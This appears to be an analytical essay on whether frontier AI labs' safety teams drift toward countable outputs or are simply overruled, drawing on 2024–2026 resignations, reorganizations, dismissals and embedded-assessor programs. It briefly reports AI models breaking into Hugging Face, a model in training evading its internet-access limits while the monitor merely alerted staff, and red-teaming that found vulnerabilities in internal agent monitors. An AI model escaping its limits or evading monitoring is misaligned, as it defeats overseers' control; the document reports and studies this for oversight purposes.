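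As a rough guess, there is a 25% chance that a safety team at a given frontier company will, within the next few years, treat passing reviews as its real aim and stop looking for dangers that the reviews don't cover. The chance that it will treat shipping mitigations the same way is nearer 10%. The first figure is not higher mainly because the pauses of 2026 show that people at two of the leading companies could still stop a launch or a training run. A company could lower that figure further by not setting launch dates until the review is over, although its sales staff would strongly object.

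## Displacement or a team that is overruled

When a company launches a model after a rushed test or closes a safety team, it may have overruled safety staff who were still committed to their mission. A team's loss of influence is therefore not enough to show that its goal has changed.

### Who holds which goal

At least four other explanations can produce the same rushed tests and closed teams.

| Explanation | What the team pursues | What the executives pursue | What one would expect to see |
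| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement | A countable output, usually without noticing the change | Anything that the output satisfies | Few objections, even when the output and the mission conflict |
| Too little power | The mission | Usually an early launch | Objections that executives heard and rejected, then resignations |
| Too few resources | The mission | The mission too, but after other things | Refused requests for compute or staff, and unfinished projects |
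| A team kept for show | Usually the mission | The company's reputation | Plenty of publicity, and advice that never changes a decision |
| A justified change of view | The mission, by other means | The same | Reasons that most of the team accepts, and a successor that gets its resources |

A team with too little power or too few resources is overruled, and a team kept for show usually is too, though its members may realize this only after everyone else does.

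One way to distinguish goal displacement from being overruled is to ask what the team would do with more power and money. A team whose goal has been displaced would produce more of the same papers or scores, while an overruled team would start the work that executives had refused. Companies rarely run this test, but resignations provide a version of it, because what people do once they can choose their work freely shows what they wanted to do.

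Journalists cover a researcher who quits in protest, but not a team that slowly stops asking hard questions. So even if displacement were more common, the public record would probably contain more cases of teams being overruled. Any reading of OpenAI's record from 2024 to 2026, the longest available, should account for this bias.

### Superalignment

When Leike left the Superalignment team in May 2024, he complained about compute and also wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2025), he also said he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites an earlier Fortune report that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

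A team that cared only about publishing papers would also want more compute, so wanting it doesn't prove that a team cares about preventing catastrophe. Leike's next move is better evidence, because he joined Anthropic within weeks to do similar research when he could probably have had a well-paid job making models more capable. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led its alignment work, followed him there in August. Fortune (2024) named seven other researchers who had left OpenAI since the spring.

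Salib (2024), a law professor, considered several explanations for the team's end in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*. He doubted that its work had become obsolete, because its leaders could have moved to other work and had no need to defend a useless team. He thought it would have been irresponsible for OpenAI to change its view within ten months, especially when its own experts were still worried. He also doubted that the team had only ever been for show, because companies don't normally advertise that their products might kill their customers. He concluded that OpenAI had most likely abandoned safety for profit.

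This doesn't quite follow, because executives who took the risk seriously might still have given scarce compute to a product due in a month. Salib also argued that people who feared AI would leave OpenAI only if it had given up on safety, because there was hardly a better place to do the work, but Leike evidently thought there was one. Still, Salib seems right that the team wasn't just for show. A company that wanted it only for its reputation would have kept it open, at little cost, instead of dissolving it in the middle of a scandal.

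The team appears to have lacked resources and, by Leike's account, influence. None of this suggests that it had come to care more about countable outputs than about its mission.

### AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and the heads of Preparedness

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for AGI. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that the team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and that OpenAI disbanded the team. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI.

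Brundage gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI. Taken alone, this could fit displacement, since a researcher whose main goal was to publish papers would hate such limits. But he used his departure to warn about the company's readiness and to argue for cooperation with China on AI safety, which suggests he wanted to publish in order to influence people. The closure of his team is weaker evidence, because companies often break up small teams when the leader leaves, and OpenAI moved the work to other departments.

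OpenAI also dissolved its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to a Platformer report that Tech Brew (2026) relayed. The seven-person team was less than two years old. It worked more on explaining the company's mission than on testing models, so its end is little evidence of whether the people who did test them had changed their goals. If any of OpenAI's teams was for show, this one is the most likely, but a team that explains a mission can also be useful to people who believe in it.

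OpenAI's Preparedness team kept changing leaders. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of the team, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post after about eight months and became, in his words, an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare. Candela said years of management had taken him away from hands-on work, and he didn't describe the move as a protest.

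Turnover among its heads can weaken a team even if nobody's goals change. A new head inherits a set of tests and a launch calendar, and needs time to learn which tests are any good. A head who stays for only eight months will mostly keep the existing tests running. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI also gave its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that judges whether safeguards are sufficient, a chair who rotates every year. Rotation brings in fresh views, as OpenAI says, but a chair with a one-year term has less time to build the standing needed to delay a launch.

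### The reorganization of 2026

On July 10, 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one leader. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, adds that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. The models' break-in at Hugging Face began the next day, so the merger can't have been a response to it.

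A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness. OpenAI denied this, telling Constantin that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its story. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the work, divided by subject, and nobody seems to have lost a job.

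The dispute is partly about what counts as a team. There may also be less to dispute than the headlines suggested, because in April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson had already described preparedness work as spread across several teams. It matters more whether anyone is still responsible for preparedness as a whole. A specialist in biology will notice that a model has become better at designing viruses, but specialists in hacking and self-improvement could each do their own job well and still miss a danger that combines the two.

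Safety lost some independence through these executive decisions about who reports to whom. When safety and research have separate heads, a disagreement between them goes to someone more senior. Under the merger, Glaese can settle it herself, and fewer people will hear of it. The decisions don't show that anyone on the safety teams had changed goals.

There is still a good case for the merger. Many safety problems begin in training, and a safety team that sees a model only shortly before launch can do little more than add a filter. Someone in charge of both groups can insist on monitoring during training or stop a run without first persuading another department. OpenAI extended its monitoring to many more training runs soon after the merger, though the break-in was a strong reason to do so under any structure. Shah's experience at Google DeepMind also suggests that getting a safeguard into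 a product requires working closely with the people who build it.

Later events give this case some support. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training after a worrying test result. Around the beginning of October, it shelved the launch of a new version of Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. A powerless safety organization could not have stopped that launch. We don't yet know whether OpenAI's safety organization could do so in a year when politicians and reporters were paying less attention.

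### David Robinson's resignation

That same week, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and explained his decision in an essay for The Atlantic. In his three and a half years at OpenAI, he had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. A team with displaced goals would mistake these documents for its mission, and hardly anyone had been more involved in producing them than Robinson.

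Robinson described his former OpenAI colleagues as people who "work hard, and try to make good choices", but said the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He blamed its culture more than any missing rule. The company releases a model, finds out what goes wrong and fixes it, which works only as long as the failures are small enough to survive. He wanted AI companies to plan as slowly as nuclear plant operators do, with several layers of backup.

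Most of this describes an overruled team, whose members know what care would require but don't get the time for it. But he also said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control, which is closer to displacement. People who have only seen safety work done between launches may come to think that this is what safety work is. They could then fall short of the mission without giving it up, because nobody around them would know what more careful work looked like.

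He also gave an example of a safeguard that would have looked fine in a list of shipped mitigations but did not do its job. After OpenAI tightened its security that summer, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was meant to shut the model down, but it only alerted staff.

Several readers on the forum Hacker News responded skeptically, suggesting that people in AI develop ethical concerns once their shares have made them rich. One reader elsewhere wanted every such essay to disclose how much stock its author had sold. Robinson's wealth has no bearing on whether the monitoring failed. But if only people with savings can afford to resign and speak out, the number of resignations understates how many colleagues agree with those who left.

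OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

### The October dismissals

On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Jasmine Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

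OpenAI said it fired all three for mishandling sensitive information. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to the company, they had broken its policies more than once and the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company gave no details in public, which is common in dismissals but means outsiders can't check its claim.

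The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

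Wang's case was about an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had been given access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it after she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

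An outsider can't tell who is right. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, took the sensible position that safety researchers shouldn't be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but that the kind of information involved matters a great deal.

We may not need to know who is right to answer the question of displacement. If OpenAI is right, three researchers were careless with confidential material, which doesn't show whether they had lost sight of the mission. If the researchers are right, they lost their jobs for pursuing the mission in a way the company disliked. Neither account describes people who had settled for papers or passed reviews.

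Their colleagues may be affected differently. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former coworkers had become afraid to speak, and that people can't tell what is allowed if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal. They asked OpenAI to clarify how its staff may work with outside groups, and the company said it agreed with their recommendations. Twenty House Democrats later asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

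The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened so far. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of four outside groups that would assess its work from inside the company.

### How an overruled team becomes a displaced one

A team can lose its mission without any member changing their mind, if the people who care most about the mission are the most likely to leave. In an invented example, 60 of the 100 people on a safety team would object to an unsafe launch even at some cost to themselves. They are often overruled, so 30% of them leave each year, compared with 10% of the others. The company replaces everyone who leaves, and half of the new hires are also objectors. After three years, the team has about 43 objectors, and the number eventually settles at 25.

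In this example, the company hires equal numbers of objectors and others, but objectors leave three times as fast, so their share of the team eventually falls to a quarter. To keep it at half, the company would have to make objectors three-quarters of its new hires or stop giving them reasons to quit.

The people who stay may also adapt. A reviewer who has asked for more time on five launches and never got it will probably not ask on the sixth. At first the reviewer is just being realistic about which arguments are worth having. But a colleague who joins after the sixth launch sees only a one-week review and learns that a week is the normal length. This would resemble the way Merton's officials adapted to their careers, except that the cause would be repeated defeat rather than seniority and a pension.

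Safety teams can also drift from their goal because they are repeatedly overruled, which the displacement argument doesn't predict. That argument attributes drift to goals that are hard to measure. The two causes probably reinforce each other, since a team that can't prove a danger is real is easier to overrule, and a team that keeps losing can still succeed at producing output that can be counted.

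There are reasons to doubt that this has gone very far at OpenAI. Some people stay at a company they distrust because they care about the mission and want to be there if a dangerous model appears. Others leave for ordinary reasons. Lilian Weng, who had led safety at OpenAI, went to a startup, and Schulman moved to the same startup after about half a year at Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, after two years of departures, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much less risky than blocking a launch alone, but a workforce that had stopped caring would be unlikely to do it.

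### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Departures from OpenAI may have strengthened Anthropic's safety teams. If committed people move from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI becomes more likely to drift and Anthropic less likely, and the industry average may hardly change. This fits Anthropic's willingness to distrust its own good scores and to pause. It also fits the order in which the companies expanded access for outside evaluators, since Altman said in September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in doing so.

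But safety researchers resign from Anthropic too. One left in September 2026 with dire warnings about where the technology was heading, and NPR reports that the break-in at Hugging Face contributed to the decision. OpenAI's models were responsible for the break-in, so the resignation can't simply mean that Anthropic had overruled its own staff. Some people resign because they object to the whole industry's pace, so a departure doesn't always mean that the person's team was overruled.

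Google DeepMind doesn't have a comparable public history of closed safety teams, though its staff may just leak less. Its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro fits neither displacement nor a healthy team. In April 2025, Obsolete noted that Google had released the model, then one of the most capable available, without a safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one that same month, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. A team that had come to see a countable output like system cards as its purpose would have insisted on one for each launch. The likelier explanation is that the people in charge of the launches didn't think the reports were worth waiting for.

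Shah's team is harder to classify. A team that follows his advice to ask the company for specific, harmless changes will seldom lose an argument, so outsiders will see few signs that it is being overruled. It might be choosing its requests wisely, or it might have stopped wanting things it wouldn't get.

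## Signs that would confirm or refute the prediction

The best evidence of a safety team's actual goal comes from situations where pursuing a countable output and serving the mission require different choices. The table lists two such situations for each output.

Because executives can overrule a team, the table separates what the team asks for from what happens.

| Output | Situation | Displaced team | Faithful team that gets its way | Overruled team | Who could observe it |
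| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | Someone spends a year on good work with no countable result | Puts colleagues with papers up for promotion first | Puts that person up just as readily | Puts that person up, but executives refuse | Managers, or an assessor who sees promotion records |
| Papers | An important question won't produce a paper | Leaves it alone | Assigns someone to it anyway | Asks for staff and doesn't get them | Team members, from project plans |
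| Benchmark scores | A held-out audit contradicts a good score | Keeps relying on the score | Drops or repairs the test | Asks to drop it, but the company still publishes the score | Assessors who can run their own tests |
| Benchmark scores | A new kind of failure has no test | Waits until somebody writes one | Investigates with whatever evidence there is | Asks for time or compute and doesn't get it | Team members, from incident records |
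| Shipped mitigations | A near miss exposes a weakness | Patches one hole and returns to its plan | Moves people to the underlying problem | Asks to move people, but launches come first | Assessors who see staffing and compute records |
| Shipped mitigations | Attackers get past an old filter | Adds another filter | Finds out why, and checks its other filters | Knows what to check but has nobody to do it | Outside attackers and the team itself |
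| Passed reviews | A model gets close to a threshold | Proposes looser wording just before the launch | Revises the wording early, and sometimes tightens it | Objects to looser wording, but executives adopt it | Anyone can compare dated versions, but only insiders see objections |
| Passed reviews | Testing turns up bad news | Softens it or leaves it out | Publishes it, except for dangerous details | Puts it in a draft, but executives cut it | Assessors who can compare drafts |

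Google DeepMind's shift away from sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's distrust of its own blackmail scores are consistent with safety teams staying faithful to their original goals. It is a worse sign that Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, though outsiders don't know who proposed the change.

Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. A team may keep using a discredited test for a month because the replacement isn't ready. A framework revision may also come shortly before a launch by chance. If a company launches a major model every two months and revises its framework at random times, almost a quarter of the revisions will fall in the two weeks before a launch. A late revision is more suspicious if it loosens the rule that the new model was about to break, and more suspicious still if this happens twice.

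### Popular signs that are weak evidence

Long safety reports are poor evidence of a team's goal. A team might write a report as long as Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 because it cares only about passing reviews and wants to look thorough, or because it cares about the mission and the models have become harder to assess. A longer list of papers is just as ambiguous.

Resignations are better evidence that executives overruled a team than that the team's goal changed. A lack of resignations is also hard to interpret, because people stay both when a team is working well and when its members have stopped asking for things the company would refuse.

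The number of outside assessors may soon become another popular sign, but a company could add an assessor every quarter without letting any of them change a decision. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions about developing AI.

### A worked example

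How much a sign should change an observer's mind depends on how much more common it is among teams whose goals have been displaced than among other teams. In this example, which uses invented percentages, an observer starts with even odds that a team's goal has been displaced and then sees three things.

| What the observer sees | Share of displaced teams that show it | Share of other teams that show it | Effect on the odds | Probability of displacement afterward |
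| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company launches a model on a test that the team knows is flawed | 60% | 30% | × 2 | 67% |
| The safety reports get longer | 90% | 80% | × 1.125 | 69% |
| The team retires a flattering benchmark of its own | 10% | 40% | × 0.25 | 36% |

The odds go from 1 to 2, then to 2.25 and finally to about 0.56, which is a probability of 36%. The longer reports hardly change the odds, and the retired benchmark outweighs the other two signs together. Starting from 25%, the rough guess above for passed reviews, would give about 16%.

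The absence of a sign is also evidence. If the team had been given good reason to retire the benchmark and hadn't done so, the last step would have multiplied the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the final probability would have been 77%. This update applies only if there was such a reason, which a team whose benchmarks all work would not have.

The first sign may not distinguish displaced teams from overruled ones, which the table groups with faithful teams under "other". Suppose that 40% of the "other" teams are overruled and the rest are faithful teams that get their way. If launches on a flawed test happen to 60% of overruled teams and 10% of faithful ones, the combined rate is the 30% in the table. A launch would still be evidence of displacement overall, but it would be equally common among displaced and overruled teams, so only the team's recommendation could tell them apart.

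Multiplying in this way also assumes that the signs are independent within each group of teams, which they often won't be. A fixed launch date can lead to a launch on a flawed test, a shortened testing period and a near miss that nobody follows up. If each of these appears in 60% of displaced teams and 30% of others, multiplying three times gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, that a team is displaced. But if a team that shows one always shows all three, the second and third add no information, and the probability is still 67%. The correct figure is probably somewhere between the two. A careful observer would estimate how often all three signs occur together in each kind of team, or count everything that came from one launch date as a single sign.

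Nobody knows the real percentages. To estimate them, researchers would need a set of teams whose goals they had established in some other way, and no such set seems to exist. For now, this arithmetic is more useful for deciding which evidence to collect than for calculating the chance that a particular team has drifted.

### What METR can see at Anthropic

Most of the useful evidence is inside the companies, and METR probably has the best access to it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and it thinks evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate.

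The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risk. So METR could ask who gets promoted, although its announced task is to assess risks, incidents and practices.

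An earlier METR assessment suggests what such access could reveal. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed staffing data, training compute and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Similar records could show whether safety staff changed projects after a near miss. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

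The public learned much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the assessment, and that it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a fair reason to hide details of how it trains models, but it would be a poor reason to hide whether a safety team had dropped a bad test. The categories in the newer agreement should make it harder to hide that.

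### What the four assessors can see at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. The program OpenAI announced two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of its terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of assessors but doesn't think the program meets Altman's commitment.

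| Assessor | What it will examine | Signs it might observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Whether tests and monitors fail, and what the team does then |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Probably few, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
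| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and later its monitoring | Failures that existing tests missed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whether good scores reflect good behavior |

Transluce's assignment comes closest to testing the prediction about benchmark scores. Its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, to review selected tests, transcripts and safety cases, and can run some of their own tests. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more, but Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

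Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This limit is serious because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was never meant for release. The full findings will at least go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. The committee can also hear complaints directly from Transluce.

Apollo Research has more time. It is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that the safety team asked for a delay and executives refused. This would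 help distinguish a team that was overruled from one whose goals had been displaced, but OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

Employees and assessors may also find it hard to start a conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. That would discourage anyone who wanted to report being overruled. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that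 no standards for such programs exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them. This delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. But it makes the sign about discredited tests harder to interpret, because a team that repairs its test only because a report is coming will look much like one that would have repaired it anyway. Assessors could help by recording when the team first learned of the problem and what it did before it knew a report was coming.

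### Evidence that nobody has been asked to collect

None of the announced programs covers promotions, pay or how a safety team divides its time. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that assessors cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models. These are sensible priorities for finding dangerous systems, but a team could do well in all three areas while neglecting everything else.

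Two of their other recommendations would help more with the signs in the table. They want assessors to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and the company to respond with a plan stating which recommendations it will adopt, followed by regular updates. Readers could then see whether effort had shifted after a warning. They also discuss unannounced visits, which would make it harder to prepare a good impression.

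In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose broader audits that examine how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave. Auditors would have access to governance records, compute allocation figures, and interviews with staff. Promotion records would be a natural addition. Employees might reasonably object to outsiders reading their performance reviews, but auditors could use records with the names removed.

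Google DeepMind's teams are harder to observe. Google joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. But the pilot assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies, so it could reveal little about the goals of the people who work there.

### What outside reviewers have found

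The published findings mostly concern Anthropic, and they are mixed. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR criticized the small sample and coarse answer options of Anthropic's staff survey, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence such as its own tests of the model.

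A team faithful to its original goal would also have dropped the saturated tests, but the survey was a weak replacement. The miscounted answer made the result slightly more reassuring. About half of all honest mistakes would do the same, so one is weak evidence of goal displacement, while ten in the same direction would be much stronger evidence.

In its August report, Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low", and disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier (summarized in ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Publishing this is evidence against goal displacement, but the gap itself is weak evidence for it, because a team that had come to care about shipping filters would be slow to check whether they still covered everything.

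The August report also provides evidence on whether companies soften bad news. Its public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

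This is perhaps the best evidence of displacement that an assessor has published so far, and it is weak. The public version left out a relevant doubt about a number close to a limit. But Anthropic gave the private version to a reviewer that it knew would publish, which would be odd if it wanted to hide something. It is also unclear whether the safety team or someone else chose the public wording.

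Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic also replaced simple definitions of its risk thresholds with more specific ones. Specific wording can make a threshold harder to evade, or it can describe the danger so narrowly that no current model meets it. To tell which happened, an assessor would need to know who proposed the new wording and what they knew about the next model at the time.

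At OpenAI, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in October. METR had found several at Anthropic in March. Any large monitoring system has weaknesses, so finding them is no evidence that a team's goal has changed. Knowing whether each company fixed only the reported vulnerabilities or also looked for similar ones would be more informative.

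Outsiders have had less opportunity to investigate incidents. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, and Charnock and colleagues note that they couldn't query the model involved or see the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. The new program at OpenAI has barely begun, and none of the findings so far is about promotions or how safety staff spend their time.

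### A test fixed in advance

Assessors should decide what would count as displacement before they read a safety team's records, because anyone who reads through two years of them will find something that looks like it. They could follow Apollo Research's approach, which is to ask a developer to state a safety claim and then try to verify or falsify it. A company could make such a claim about its teams, for instance that they stop relying on a test once a held-out audit contradicts it.

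1. The assessors list every safety team at the participating companies on a set date and follow each one for two years, even if its company renames or dissolves it.
2. They define the situations that count: a held-out audit contradicts a score, a near miss occurs, a model approaches a threshold, or testing turns up bad news. They create some of these themselves by auditing benchmarks that they pick at random.
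3. Each time, they record what the team recommended before executives decided, and what its staff were working on 90 days later.
4. Two reviewers, who see the records without the company's name or the team's output, separately classify the team's conduct as faithful, displaced or unclear. If executives rejected a faithful recommendation, the reviewers mark it as overruled, and it doesn't count toward displacement.
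5. A team counts as displaced if it had at least six clear cases and favored the output over the mission in more than half of them.

The second step matters most, because a company that chose which benchmarks to audit could choose good ones. The fourth step will work imperfectly, because a reviewer who follows the industry will often guess which company a record came from.

The prediction is that displacement is *likely*, which can reasonably mean that it happens in more than half of safety teams. Suppose 20 teams have enough clear cases. If displacement happened in exactly half of all such teams, the chance of finding it in five or fewer of the 20 would be about 2%, and so would the chance of finding it in 15 or more. So five or fewer would refute the prediction, 15 or more would confirm it, and anything in between would leave it open. Teams at the same company share executives and hiring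 practices, so 20 teams provide less evidence than 20 independent ones would. The result should therefore also hold when the assessors leave out any single company.

The assessors couldn't tell from the total number of drifting teams whether measurability is the cause, so they would also classify the teams beforehand by how measurable their work is, from filters against known misuse (most measurable) to research on future models (least). If 8 of the 10 teams with the least measurable work drifted and only 2 of the other 10 did, the argument would have strong support, because a gap that large in the predicted direction would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. If the two groups drifted equally often, commercial pressure or repeated defeat would be a better explanation, even if most teams had drifted.

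Testing whether companies reward countable output, and not just whether teams pursue it, requires a separate comparison of promotions. Outside experts could rate the quality of safety staff's work without knowing who had been promoted. The assessors would then check whether people with more papers or shipped mitigations were promoted faster than others with equally good ratings.

Teams that knew the details of the test could game it, for instance by retiring a benchmark that nobody used anymore. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against this. The assessors could give the full plan to a third party and publish only a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the document. After two years they would release the plan so that anyone could check it against the fingerprint.

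Companies would have to let the assessors see drafts, recommendations and staffing plans, and publish the number of teams in each category without redaction, since those totals contain no technical secrets. If some companies still refuse, the assessors should report those companies' teams as missing rather than assume that they have drifted. If safety teams had opposed most of the bad decisions, that would also count against the prediction, and the remedy would be to give the teams more power.
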